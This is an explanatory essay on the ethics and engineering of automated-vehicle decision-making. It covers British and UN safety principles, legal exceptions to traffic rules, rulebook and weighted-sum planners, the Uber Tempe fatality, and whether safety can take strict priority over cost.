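Great Britain is setting a general standard of safe driving instead of a list of crash priorities. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles, which will guide decisions about whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer than they would be without the vehicles.

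The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains ten draft principles on matters such as obeying traffic law, controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards and behaving predictably. None of them ranks human life, animals and property, or sets a rule for choosing between potential victims. Under Principle 6, vehicles should minimise risk to their occupants and other road users without disproportionately increasing the risk to any group. A hypothetical fleet that prevented 100 deaths a year among car passengers but caused 20 more among cyclists would probably breach this principle, even though total deaths would fall by 80.

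Principle 7 calls for particular care around people at greater risk, including children, older adults and disabled people. A car may need to recognise a child in order to slow down for her. The German ban on distinctions by age applies when an accident is already unavoidable, so it does not necessarily conflict with this. Software could use a person's apparent age to choose a safe speed but ignore it when choosing between two victims.

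"Careful and competent" gives engineers little guidance about rare dilemmas. Public participants in the department's research often found the phrase somewhat ambiguous and described it more in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, than statistics. The department also decided against a numerical safety target for now, because Britain has too few self-driving vehicles to provide enough data and collision figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road. The draft should help an examiner assess whether a car approaches a crossing sensibly, but it would not settle how many euros of damage the car should accept to avoid a small risk of injury.

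As of October 2026, the ten principles are still a draft. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), a trade association for insurance brokers.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. Countries will use Regulation No. 185 to approve vehicles. It sets a general standard that vehicles must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to the draft wording quoted in *Automated vehicles*. Manufacturers must present a safety case, which is a set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk.

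In GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting explains that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after deployment than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer might therefore defend either a well-tested aggregate objective or a set of exception rules, depending on the evidence and national law.

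The experts also discussed whether the definition of "other road user" should include animals, as an organisation called Sentient Futures had proposed in May 2026. Some experts asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question until July. The draft already listed animal behaviours that vehicles should be able to handle, but recognising an animal as a hazard does not settle how to weigh its life against damage to a car.

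Sources give different dates for when the UN rules take effect. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gives an expected date about a month after adoption, while the British consultation gives early 2027 for the regulation.

### May a car break a traffic rule to avoid a crash?

Traffic law already contains exceptions. In Great Britain, drivers normally must not cross a solid white centre line on their side of the road. But the regulations on traffic signs let them cross it to avoid an accident or pass a stationary vehicle, among other reasons. If a child runs out and the opposite lane is empty, a driver who crosses the line to avoid hitting the child commits no offence under that rule.

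Where a rule has no exception of this kind, a general defence of necessity may justify breaking it. German law on minor offences allows people to break a rule to avert an immediate danger if they have no other way to avert it, the interest they protect substantially outweighs the one they harm, and their action is an appropriate means. This exception rule relies on weighing interests. Saving a child's life would easily outweigh a ban on crossing an empty lane, but saving a few minutes would not.

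Automated vehicles complicate the defence, because the person who wrote the software faced no immediate danger. A court would have to decide how a rule meant for people in emergencies applies to design decisions a manufacturer made earlier. China's draft road traffic law would at least identify who has to answer for a violation. Under Article 97, this would generally be the manufacturer or importer if the automation was active, according to Newly Possible's *Guide to Provisions Relevant to Automated Driving*.

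Under section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act, a vehicle that can continue its journey only by breaking traffic law must first enter a minimal-risk state, normally by stopping safely. It can then propose a manoeuvre to a human technical supervisor, who decides whether to approve it. This would work for a car stuck behind a broken-down van beside a solid line, but not when a child runs into the road, because the supervisor would have no time to respond. In that situation, the vehicle's duty to reduce harm supports crossing the line, but the section does not explain how far this duty can override a traffic rule.

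The British Act also counts a vehicle as driving legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. This standard is useful for approving imperfect software, but it does not specify which infractions the planner should commit on purpose.

Writing the exceptions into code is difficult too. Prakken (2017), in *On the problem of making autonomous vehicles conform to traffic law*, examined Dutch law and identified exceptions, conflicting rules, vague terms and the need for common sense as obstacles. A driver can use judgement to apply even the British permission to cross a line "to avoid an accident", but software needs some way to decide whether a 5% chance of a collision is enough.

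Bonnefon and colleagues regarded traffic rules as a means to road safety. They recommended that authorities consider when to change a rule, when to let a vehicle depart from it, and when to leave that decision to a human. Reed and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, developed this recommendation using two examples, speeding and mounting the pavement. They thought current traffic rules were unsuitable for automated vehicles, but they also opposed writing a separate set. They proposed that governments define "ethical goal functions" for the software to optimise, with input from citizens.

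This would be an aggregate objective with publicly chosen values, so manufacturers would no longer have to invent the weights. It could also handle situations that legislators had not foreseen. But other road users depend on traffic rules to predict what a car will do. If the car crossed a solid line whenever doing so slightly improved its score, it could create new dangers, especially if its predictions were wrong. The function would have to include the value of predictable behaviour, or a separate rule would have to allow the car to break traffic rules only in emergencies.

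Gerdes and colleagues defend a more limited permission in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*. They start from the duty of care that road users owe one another under American law. An automated vehicle should normally meet this duty by obeying the traffic code, but it may break the code when necessary to avoid a collision. If somebody else causes the danger, the vehicle should try to avoid hitting that person, as long as doing so does not violate its duty of care to anyone else.

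Suppose a cyclist swerves in front of the car. If the opposite lane is empty, the car may cross the solid line to avoid him. If a motorcyclist is approaching in that lane, the car should brake as hard as it can and stay on its side, even if the cyclist is then somewhat more likely to die than the motorcyclist would be if the car swerved. Under an aggregate objective that counted only expected deaths, the car would swerve. The principle protects the motorcyclist much as the German code protects uninvolved people, but designers would still have to decide how much risk to her violates the duty of care.

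## How are priority rules built into a planner, and can a single objective imitate them?

Legal texts such as the German code state a few priorities, but a planner has to apply them to many trajectories several times a second. It can do this with a **rulebook**, one approach in which driving rules are ordered by priority, though some may be left unranked against each other. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the idea for the cars of nuTonomy, a self-driving company within the Aptiv group, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019).

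### How a rulebook ranks trajectories

Each rule in a rulebook is a formula that gives every trajectory a **violation score**, a number that measures how badly the trajectory breaks the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. The formula also accounts for the movements of other road users, since a path that is harmless on an empty road can be deadly on a busy one.

Designers have to think about what the car should do when it cannot keep a rule. For a 45 km/h speed limit, Censi and colleagues prefer to score the time the car spends above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. If any breach simply scored 1, a car that had to speed for a moment would gain nothing by slowing down again. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy that reaches human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone still slows down as much as possible.

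The designers then place one rule above another, give two rules equal rank, or leave them unranked relative to each other. Under this ranking, trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x breaks less badly than y does. When the rules are ranked in a single order from most to least important, this is strict priority.

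Censi and colleagues illustrate the definition with a car that meets an obstacle in its lane. Trajectory a leaves the car stuck behind the obstacle. Trajectory b squeezes past without leaving the lane, while c and d cross the lane boundary and keep a proper distance.

| Rule | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockage | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeping | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clearance from the obstacle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
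| Path length | shortest | second | third | longest |

Suppose blockage has the highest priority and path length the lowest, with lane keeping and clearance in between and unranked against each other. Then trajectory b is better than a, despite its longer path, because it gets past the obstacle. Trajectories c and d are better than a for the same reason. Trajectory c is better than d because it is shorter and the two tie on everything else. But b and c cannot be ranked against each other. Trajectory b does worse on clearance and c does worse on lane keeping. Only a better result on blockage could make up for either shortfall, and they tie on blockage.

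If the designers put lane keeping above clearance, the order from best to worst becomes b, c, d, a. If they put clearance first, it becomes c, d, b, a. In planning tests for nuTonomy's research car, reversing this priority alone moved the car across the lane boundary.

Censi and colleagues leave rules unranked on purpose. They want national or global regulation to settle the priorities that concern safety and liability, after a public debate, and manufacturers to fill in the rest. This resembles Eckersley's proposal to leave some outcomes unranked, but the resemblance ends when a car has to drive. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, point out that an incomplete order can leave several trajectories unranked against each other, so the planner needs another way to choose one. At nuTonomy, developers added priorities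 until the order was complete.

A rulebook can also include an aggregate objective, because designers may merge rules of equal rank into one weighted sum. In another of nuTonomy's tests, the car's path depended on the relative weights of the penalties for changing lanes near a junction and for turning sharply. The company's own rulebook had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals", in roughly a dozen priority groups. With that many rules in so few groups, the planner could still do a good deal of weighing within each group.

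An ordered list of priorities can be arranged to fit different moral theories. *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Millan Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse, 2020) defines eight concerns about harm to the vehicle's user and harm to others. It orders them in six ways to fit theories that include utilitarianism, altruism and egoism, and proposes letting the user choose which ordering to use.

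### A crash that is someone else's fault

The at-fault example from Censi and colleagues shows how much difference one priority can make. A car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, both moving slowly towards it. One is in the oncoming lane, where it belongs, and the other is in the car's own lane, driving against the traffic. With its braking limited to 3.5 m/s², the car needs almost 13 metres to stop, so it will hit one of them.

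The violation score is the car's expected speed at impact. When one rule covers all collisions and a wrong-way vehicle approaches, the planner swerves into the oncoming lane because that gives the car more distance to brake. In another version, the designers split the rule in two and give avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault priority over avoiding collisions that somebody else causes. The planner then stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle.

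Many people would find that fairer, for the reason Kamm and Kauppinen gave about reckless road users. But strict priority lets fault outweigh any difference in severity. Under the same rulebook, the car would hit the wrong-way vehicle at 80 km/h to avoid touching the other one at 5 km/h, even if the wrong-way driver had only swerved to miss a child. Designers could rank a rule against serious injury to anyone above the one about fault. But computed risks hardly ever tie, so fault would then seldom decide a case unless small differences counted as ties.

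### Rules with exceptions

Lawyers usually write a priority as an exception to a general rule, as in the British permission to cross a solid line to avoid an accident. Defeasible logic, a family of formal systems for modeling legal reasoning, keeps this form. One application to overtaking rules, in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), lists the logic's five components: facts, strict rules that always hold, defeasible rules that contrary evidence can defeat, defeaters that block a conclusion without proving its opposite, and a superiority relation that determines which of two conflicting rules wins. A new fact can remove a conclusion in defeasible logic, which never happens in ordinary logic.

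Sartor and Wyner (2025), in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, encode part of the British Highway Code in this way. Rule 171 requires a vehicle to stop before the solid white line at a junction that also has a stop sign. They add the condition that no exception applies, and they treat emergency vehicles as an exception. Given only that a vehicle is at such a junction, the program concludes that it must stop. If the input also states that the vehicle is an ambulance, the program no longer concludes this.

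Their second exception covers any vehicle with a justification of its own, such as rushing a patient to hospital. The vehicle logs the situation and its reasoning, and a separate program called the validator, acting as a police officer or judge, later decides whether to impose a penalty. In the current code, any stated justification triggers the exception, even being late for work. Penalty points provide some restraint, because the vehicle may break a rule only if it has enough points left to cover the penalty. Sartor and Wyner present this as a proof of concept, though it is an odd example of an exception rule because it also assigns a number of points to breaking a rule.

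Researchers still use default rules with priorities. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes right-of-way rules this way because they conflict, have exceptions and must work with incomplete information.

A car may drive differently depending on whether a rule is outranked by another rule or suspended by an exception. In a rulebook, a car that crosses a solid line to avoid a child keeps adding to its violation score until it returns to its lane, so it returns as soon as it safely can. Under a plain exception, the ban on crossing the line stops applying, so designers would need a further rule to bring the car back.

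### Turning a hierarchy into one sum

A planner can follow strict priority exactly by solving a series of problems. It finds the lowest possible violation of the top rule, keeps only the trajectories that achieve it, searches those for the lowest violation of the next rule, and so on. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, count one calculation for each priority level and one more for performance goals. The planner must repeat the series 10 to 100 times a second. A single score that led to the same choice would save a lot of computing.

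Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, constructed such a score for rules that a trajectory either satisfies or breaks. With N rules there are 2^N possible combinations, which the hierarchy puts in order. Their reward, where more is better, is

R = Σ ( a^(N−i+1) · s(i) + ρ(i) / N )

The sum runs over the rules, with i = 1 for the most important. The term s(i) is 1 if the trajectory satisfies rule i and 0 otherwise. The number a must be greater than 2. The last term, ρ(i), measures the margin by which the trajectory satisfies or violates rule i, on a scale from −a/2 to a/2. It only breaks ties.

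For three rules and a = 2.01, the weights are about 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01. Without the tie-breaker, the eight combinations score as follows.

| Rank | Rules satisfied | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 14.17 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 12.16 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 10.13 |
| 4 | 1 only | 8.12 |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | 6.05 |
| 6 | 2 only | 4.04 |
| 7 | 3 only | 2.01 |
| 8 | none | 0 |

The first rule is worth 2.07 points more than the other two combined. The tie-breaker can shift the comparison by at most 2.01 points, so it can never reverse the order. The value of a must be greater than 2, or the margin would be too small. A planner that maximises this sum therefore obeys the hierarchy, even though its code contains no explicit priority rule. Veer and colleagues report that the planner produced a new plan about 7 to 10 times a second.

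Because the score treats each rule as either satisfied or broken, a collision at 50 km/h loses the same 8.12 points as one at 10 km/h, and the two differ only in the tie-breaker. Suppose a collision is unavoidable and the second rule forbids crossing a solid line. The planner would hit something at 50 km/h inside its lane rather than at 10 km/h across the line, because crossing the line loses 4.04 points and the difference in severity changes the score by at most 0.67. Designers could avoid this by splitting the collision rule into several, for example with a ban on impacts above 30 km/h as the top rule and a ban on all impacts ranked lower.

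The version that runs in the planner also differs slightly from the one in the proof. Fast optimisation methods cannot handle a score that jumps, so Veer and colleagues replace each jump with a steep curve. As a result, a trajectory that narrowly breaks a rule still gets some of the points for it. In one of their illustrations, with the steepness set to 30, a trajectory that breaks rule one by 0.01 on the ρ scale gets 3.46 points for it, while one that satisfies it by 0.01 gets 4.66. If the first trajectory satisfies rule three and the second does not, the first gets 2.01 extra points and scores higher overall. Such reversals happen only very near the boundary, and building a safety margin into rule one would make most of them harmless.

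### Why a score cannot copy strict priority completely

The construction works because each rule has only two possible results. No score can represent strict priority among quantities that vary continuously, such as kinetic energy, time above a speed limit and the chance of an injury. The economist Gérard Debreu published the proof in 1954, and *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) applies it to rulebooks.

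The van case illustrates the idea behind the proof, with the chance of injury ranked first and property damage second. At a 1% chance of injury, an option with no damage must score better than one with 30,000 euros of damage, so there is a gap between the two scores. The same holds at 1.1%, 1.01% and every other chance. These gaps cannot overlap, because any option with a lower chance of injury must score better than any option with a higher one. Each gap contains at least one fraction of two whole numbers. But there are more possible chances between 0 and 1 than such fractions, so the gaps cannot all exist.

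A very high weight only moves the point at which the car's choice switches, as with the price of a death. At 100 billion euros per serious injury, the car would still accept an extra chance of serious injury of just under 3 in 10 million to spare the van. Penlington and colleagues add that, in general, no finite set of weights works for every pair of options, and that very uneven weights make the calculation unstable. Their method starts with moderate weights and shrinks those of the lower rules during the calculation, so the priority order emerges only in the limit.

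Debreu's theorem matters less if designers round violations. Halder and colleagues sort each violation into one of a limited number of levels, then combine the levels into a single number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. With three rules and ten levels each, a trajectory with violations of 4, 0 and 7 scores 407 and beats one with violations of 4, 1 and 0, which scores 410. An ordinary planner can minimise this number, and it never trades a higher rule for a lower one.

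Rounding changes the rule, perhaps for the better. If the planner rounded chances to the nearest hundredth of a percentage point, the earlier 0.100% and 0.101% chances of injury would tie, and the car would spare the van. But the boundaries would be arbitrary, so chances of 0.104% and 0.106% would round to different values although they are almost the same.

A planner's score does not have to reproduce the priority rules' full ranking of trajectories, as long as it puts the best trajectory first. Hajieghrary and colleagues, of the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, worked out when a weighted sum achieves this in convex problems, where the planner cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. They found that the shape of the penalty matters as much as its size.

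For example, suppose the car gains 10 points in saved time for every km/h above the limit. If the penalty is w points per km/h, any w above 10 keeps the car at the limit. If the penalty is w times the square of the excess, the car scores highest at 5/w km/h above the limit, which is 0.05 km/h when w is 100. The excess never reaches zero, however large w is, because the squared penalty for a small enough excess is always less than the points gained.

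Engineers often choose widely separated weights, such as 100, 10 and 1 for safety, law and comfort. Hajieghrary and colleagues calculated weights that reproduce the hierarchy in simulated driving, and in nine of eleven types of scenario these were nearly equal. Every rule, including the lowest, needs enough weight to outweigh the performance goal. Where their analysis set a minimum weight for comfort, it was about 89, while the usual method gave 10. However, a set of weights typically stayed valid for only one planning step, and none stayed valid throughout a drive. The researchers suggest using a weighted sum when a monitor finds no problem and returning to the full series of calculations otherwise, but their monitor caught only some of the failures.

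### What happens when outcomes are uncertain

Two scoring functions can rank outcomes identically when the outcomes are known and still lead to very different driving when they are uncertain. In the reward from Veer and colleagues, any value of *a* above 2 produces the same ranking. But a planner that maximises an expected score also uses the differences between scores, which depend on *a*.

Take three rules. The first forbids collisions, the second forbids crossing a solid line, and the third requires the car to keep moving. If the car stops, it satisfies the first two for certain and breaks the third. If it drives on, it satisfies the second and third but has a probability p of a collision. Driving on has the higher expected score if

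(1 − p) · a³ + a² + a > a³ + a²

This simplifies to p < 1/a². With a = 2.01, the car would accept up to about a 25% chance of collision to keep moving. To satisfy the second rule instead, it would accept a chance of up to 1/a, or almost 50%.

| a | Chance of breaking rule one accepted to secure rule two | The same to secure rule three |
|---|---|---|
| 2.01 | 49.8% | 24.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |

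These figures are calculated from the published formula and are not results in the paper. They ignore the tie-breaker, which could raise or lower them considerably. Veer and colleagues take the predicted scene as given and leave uncertainty to future work, so they do not propose maximising the expected sum. But a developer who weighted the reward by probability in the usual way would get this behaviour. A larger a reduces the accepted risk but never to zero, and the designers would have to choose a according to how much risk they can accept. That choice would set an exchange rate between the rules, which the hierarchy was supposed to make unnecessary.

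Designers can instead apply the priorities to risks. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives each rule its own risk measure and threshold. The measure could be the average violation, the worst possible violation, or the level the violation stays below with, say, 99.9% probability. Each rule becomes a threshold rule, because only the amount by which its risk exceeds the threshold counts as a violation. Trajectories below the threshold tie on that rule, and lower-priority rules can decide between them.

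In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is driving at 15 metres per second, with pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. There is a small chance that one of them will step into the road, and that chance rises if the car slows down, because they may think the car is letting them cross. Avoiding pedestrians has the highest priority, followed by lane keeping. Traffic flow and passenger comfort come last and are not ranked against each other.

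| Trajectory | Chance of hitting a pedestrian | Speed at impact | Other rules it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed and position | 0.1% | 15 m/s | none |
| Slow down gently | 1% | about 13 m/s | traffic flow |
| Brake to a stop | 0% | none | traffic flow, comfort |
| Move one metre sideways | 0% | none | lane keeping |

If the designers tolerate a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car should carry on. If they tolerate less, it should brake to a stop, or move sideways if they also tolerate a metre's deviation from the lane. If they judge each trajectory by its worst possible impact and tolerate impacts of up to 14 m/s, the car should slow down gently, although a collision is then ten times as likely as if it carried on. Each of the four trajectories is best under some setting, even though the order of the rules stays the same.

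### Can every moral rule be rewritten as a total?

Philosophers have a parallel debate about *consequentializing*, which means rewriting a theory that contains moral rules as one that ranks outcomes and requires people to bring about the best one. James Dreier argued in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993) that this is possible for a wide range of theories, provided the ranking can differ between people. Douglas Portmore argued in *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007) that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart that permits and forbids the same acts.

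A rule might forbid a car to kill an uninvolved person, even to prevent two other cars from each killing one. A car that ranks outcomes only by the number of deaths would break this rule. But the ranking can also take into account who did the killing, and place "this car kills one person" below "two other cars each kill one". A car that always brings about the outcome it ranks highest will then obey the rule. Each of the other cars needs a different ranking, with its own killings at the bottom. The at-fault rule from Censi and colleagues likewise treats collisions that the car itself causes as a separate and worse category.

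Campbell Brown objected in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that the method fails if consequentialism must have a definite meaning. If everyone must use the same ranking, no ranking can capture the rule about killing. The method also fails for theories that allow real moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong, because a consequentialist always permits the best option. The German Commission's view that no program for choosing between lives can be ethically beyond question comes fairly close to such a theory.

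If Portmore's claim is right, nobody can tell from a car's choices between known outcomes whether its designers think in rules or in totals, so it would be a mistake to call all scoring software utilitarian. But the claim concerns only which acts a theory permits. The ranking is built to fit the rule's verdicts, so it cannot show that the rule was justified. It is also little help in new cases. A designer who knows only that the deaths of uninvolved people rank last cannot ask whether the reason for protecting them, such as that they never agreed to the risk, also covers a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb.

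The equivalence is even weaker for software. A philosopher only needs to rank outcomes, but a planner with a single objective must assign each outcome a number, and Debreu's theorem shows that some rankings can't be represented this way. Even when a ranking can be, the order of outcomes that are certain does not determine how much risk to accept, as the different values of *a* demonstrate.

### What still separates the two methods

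An engineer can usually explain a rulebook's choice in one sentence, by naming the highest-priority rule on which the two trajectories differed. For example, the car crossed the line because it would otherwise have hit something. Wongpiromsarn proves a general version of this for risk-aware rulebooks: if a rejected trajectory has a lower risk score than the chosen one on some rule, the chosen trajectory has a lower risk score on another rule that is not lower in priority. With a weighted sum, the explanation may be that the chosen trajectory's total was 41.2 and the rejected one's was 43.7, with a dozen terms contributing to each total.

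This advantage is easy to overstate. Halder and colleagues cite user studies that cast doubt on how well people understand signal temporal logic, a formal language for writing driving rules that involve time. A list of 200 rules would be hard for anyone to take in. The priority order also doesn't show the numbers inside the rules, such as the distance at which the clearance rule starts to apply, and those numbers determined the outcome in the pedestrian example.

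The approaches differ more clearly in how they are tuned. According to Halder and colleagues, good weights depend heavily on the driving situation, and designers often have to convert the terms to a common scale first. Veer and colleagues used the same settings in all their test scenarios. When they needed a rule about stop signs, they inserted it in fourth place and used the formula to calculate the weights. A new rule at the bottom of a rulebook can only settle cases that the existing rules leave tied or unranked, whereas a new term in a weighted sum can change any decision unless its weight is tiny.

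An auditor can check a hierarchy by searching the records for a case in which the car broke a higher rule to satisfy a lower one, and one such case is enough to show a fault. Weights can be inspected too, as Goodall noted, but it is hard to tell from the weights alone which trade-offs the car will make. A weighted sum meant to imitate a hierarchy may be the hardest system to audit, because its documents would describe strict priorities while the software might depart from them for a few planning steps at a time without anyone noticing.

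Designers have to make more decisions about risk for a rulebook than for a single objective. To minimise expected harm, they set a weight for each kind of harm and can then apply it to any probability. In a risk-aware rulebook, every rule needs both a measure of risk and a threshold, so even nuTonomy's 15 rules would have required 30 choices. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) offers an algorithm for finding the best driving policy, but designers must first make these choices, such as whether a 0.1% chance of hitting a pedestrian is acceptable.

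## Can health come strictly before profit when every trip carries some risk?

Accepting a small chance of hitting a pedestrian usually brings some benefit, and in a commercial fleet that benefit is often worth money. A robotaxi can carry more passengers in a day if it drives faster and doesn't wait behind cyclists. Braking hard for a plastic bag annoys passengers, and hitting a parked van leaves somebody with a repair bill. Delaying the launch for more testing also loses revenue. To use invented figures, if 1,000 cars could each earn 300 euros a day, every extra month of testing would lose 9 million euros.

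Even if profit does not appear in the code, it can affect how a car drives through the terms for speed, comfort and damage, or through decisions that managers make before a trip, such as how many people supervise a test drive.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo, was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at 45 mph. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it recognised that a collision was imminent, the car could no longer avoid her within the braking limits Uber had set.

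The car could still have slowed down, but Uber had designed it not to brake hard in an emergency if braking would only make the crash less severe and not prevent it. Uber relied on the operator to brake in those cases, and she was looking at her phone. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

The article *Blind Spot* reports that Uber's developers had disabled emergency braking and steering because these functions were known to behave erratically. It puts the car's speed at 40 mph 1.2 seconds before impact. By a rough calculation, if the car had taken half a second to react from that point and then braked at 7 m/s², it would have hit the pedestrian at about 27 mph, with roughly half the energy.

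Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking during computer control, without fully replacing them. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection. Less than five months before the crash, the company had cut its test car crews from two operators to one (Fortune, 2019). A smaller crew costs less, though that does not prove money was the reason.

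Calling this a choice of profit over health would be too simple. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors. Unnecessary hard braking can also injure people, for example if the car behind runs into the test car. A designer who put health first would therefore have to ignore discomfort and compare the injuries from false alarms with those from braking too late or too gently. The NTSB criticized Uber for not managing such risks adequately.

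The crash also shows the harm that an early start on public roads can cause. Fortune reported that Uber later told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. But developers always have better software later, so they cannot decide when to begin from this comparison alone.

### What firms owe to people outside the car

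Manufacturers can also profit from risk by selling cars that protect their occupants at other people's expense. Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, argues that it would be wrong to do this, even though surveys suggest that most customers would prefer such cars.

In one of his cases, a bus with a human driver and 30 passengers has strayed into the path of an autonomous car on a narrow cliff road. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance of going over the cliff and killing everyone on board. If the car drives into the rock wall instead, its only occupant has a 10% chance of dying and, if he survives, a 50% chance of a serious injury. The bus then has a 99% chance of continuing safely. A car that always protected its occupant would stay in the lane, even though that leads to about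 28 expected deaths, compared with at most 0.4 for hitting the wall.

Berkey's principle, Fair Risk Distribution, requires firms to spread road risks as equally as possible unless there is a compelling moral reason not to. Reducing total harm is one such reason. Another is that pedestrians and cyclists put others at little risk, so they may deserve more protection than people in vehicles. Autonomous cars will probably be expensive at first, and Berkey's main concern is that if they shift risk onto other vehicles, richer people will buy safety by endangering those who can't afford to switch. If everyone could afford an autonomous car, he would allow some priority for its occupants, since they would have chosen the safer technology.

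One objection is that carmakers already sell large SUVs, which protect their occupants and endanger people in smaller cars, and few people accuse them of wrongdoing. Berkey replies that perhaps more people should. A second objection is that even self-protective autonomous cars might make everyone safer than today, so insisting on fairness could delay a benefit for all. Berkey agrees that self-protective cars would be better if the only alternative were delay. But he thinks firms could explain to customers that a fairly programmed car is still much safer for them than driving themselves.

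He also concedes that although no firm may be the first to sell cars that systematically prioritize their occupants, the others are probably allowed to follow once one has. A single unscrupulous company would then release all its competitors from the duty not to sell such cars. A law that binds every firm, like the EU's 2022 ban on prioritizing occupants, avoids this problem.

Berkey's argument limits how firms may make money from risk, but it does not say how much they must spend to reduce it.

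### What the strict rule would cost

The health-before-profit rule is the most demanding answer. It gives health strict priority, so money counts only when the chances of injury are equal. Its appeal is that no company could defend an injury by pointing to the money it saved.

The main problem with the rule is that it ignores how small a risk is. Suppose the car can remove a 0.001% chance of injury by accepting 30,000 euros of damage. The rule requires it to do so. Over 100,000 such cases, the rule would cause 3 billion euros of damage to prevent, on average, one injury. In the van example, the same damage removed a much larger risk, at a cost of about 3.3 million euros per injury avoided, yet the rule treats the two cases alike.

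A rule that puts health strictly before profit would keep every car parked, because every trip carries some risk. Asimov's first law, taken literally, would do the same. Roboticists call a version of this the freezing robot problem, in which a machine that accepts no risk of collision cannot move through a crowd.

Even if the rule applies only once the car is on the road, the car should keep slowing down until going any slower would itself cause danger, if only health counts. Driving at 49 km/h is usually slightly safer than at 50, and 48 is slightly safer than 49. On a motorway, slowing down becomes dangerous early, because other drivers may run into a slow car, but then the car should take the next exit.

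Money can also protect health. Spending 3 billion euros on guard rails or crossings would presumably prevent far more than one injury. The owner of an undamaged van will not spend the savings on guard rails, so this argument doesn't cover every case. But a manufacturer with a fixed safety budget could prevent more injuries by ignoring some tiny risks and spending the money on larger ones.

The cognitive scientist Leon Sütfeld raises a similar problem with an animal instead of money. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Should a self-driving car ever run people over on purpose?*, he asks whether a car that always puts human well-being first may avoid a dog if there is "ever so little chance of mild injury" to a person. Under strict priority, the car would have to run over the dog to spare its passenger a one-in-a-million chance of a bruise, unless hitting the dog was just as risky for the passenger.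 Sütfeld concludes that categorical rules often fail to produce reasonable decisions in complex situations. His example is a good argument against a rule that covers every injury at every probability, but a rule that covered only serious injuries, or only chances above some minimum, would let the car brake for the dog.

### Why a minimum probability causes trouble

Philosophers have examined such minimums in a debate about absolute prohibitions, which began in its current form with *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006). In the paper's example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, but nobody knows whether he is causing the avalanche on purpose. Suppose that killing an innocent person is always wrong, and that the skier counts as innocent if he is causing the avalanche by accident.

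If shooting someone is wrong whenever there is any chance he is innocent, the prohibition will block almost every act of defence, because there is nearly always some chance. If shooting is wrong only when he is certainly innocent, the prohibition will almost never apply. The remaining option is to set a threshold, such as a 10% chance of innocence, above which shooting is forbidden whatever the benefits. Jackson and Smith object that a threshold can permit each of two acts separately but forbid doing both.

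Suppose a car may not impose more than a 1-in-100,000 chance of serious injury, however much time it would save. On a narrow road it comes up behind a cyclist, and further on behind another. Passing either one without waiting carries a 0.8-in-100,000 chance of seriously injuring them. Each risk is below the limit, so the car may weigh it against the time saved, and both times it decides to pass. But the chance of seriously injuring at least one of the cyclists is about 1.6 in 100,000, so the rule would forbid the two passes if they counted as one act.

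This problem is more serious than it may look, because the threshold rule violates a principle that Huemer (2010) sets out in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*. If each of two acts is right whether or not you do the other, then doing both is right. The principle allows for acts that are fine separately but terrible together. For example, cutting either of two wires might disarm a bomb, while cutting both sets it off, so whether it is right to cut one depends on whether you cut the other. But passing the first cyclist does not make it any more dangerous to pass the second.

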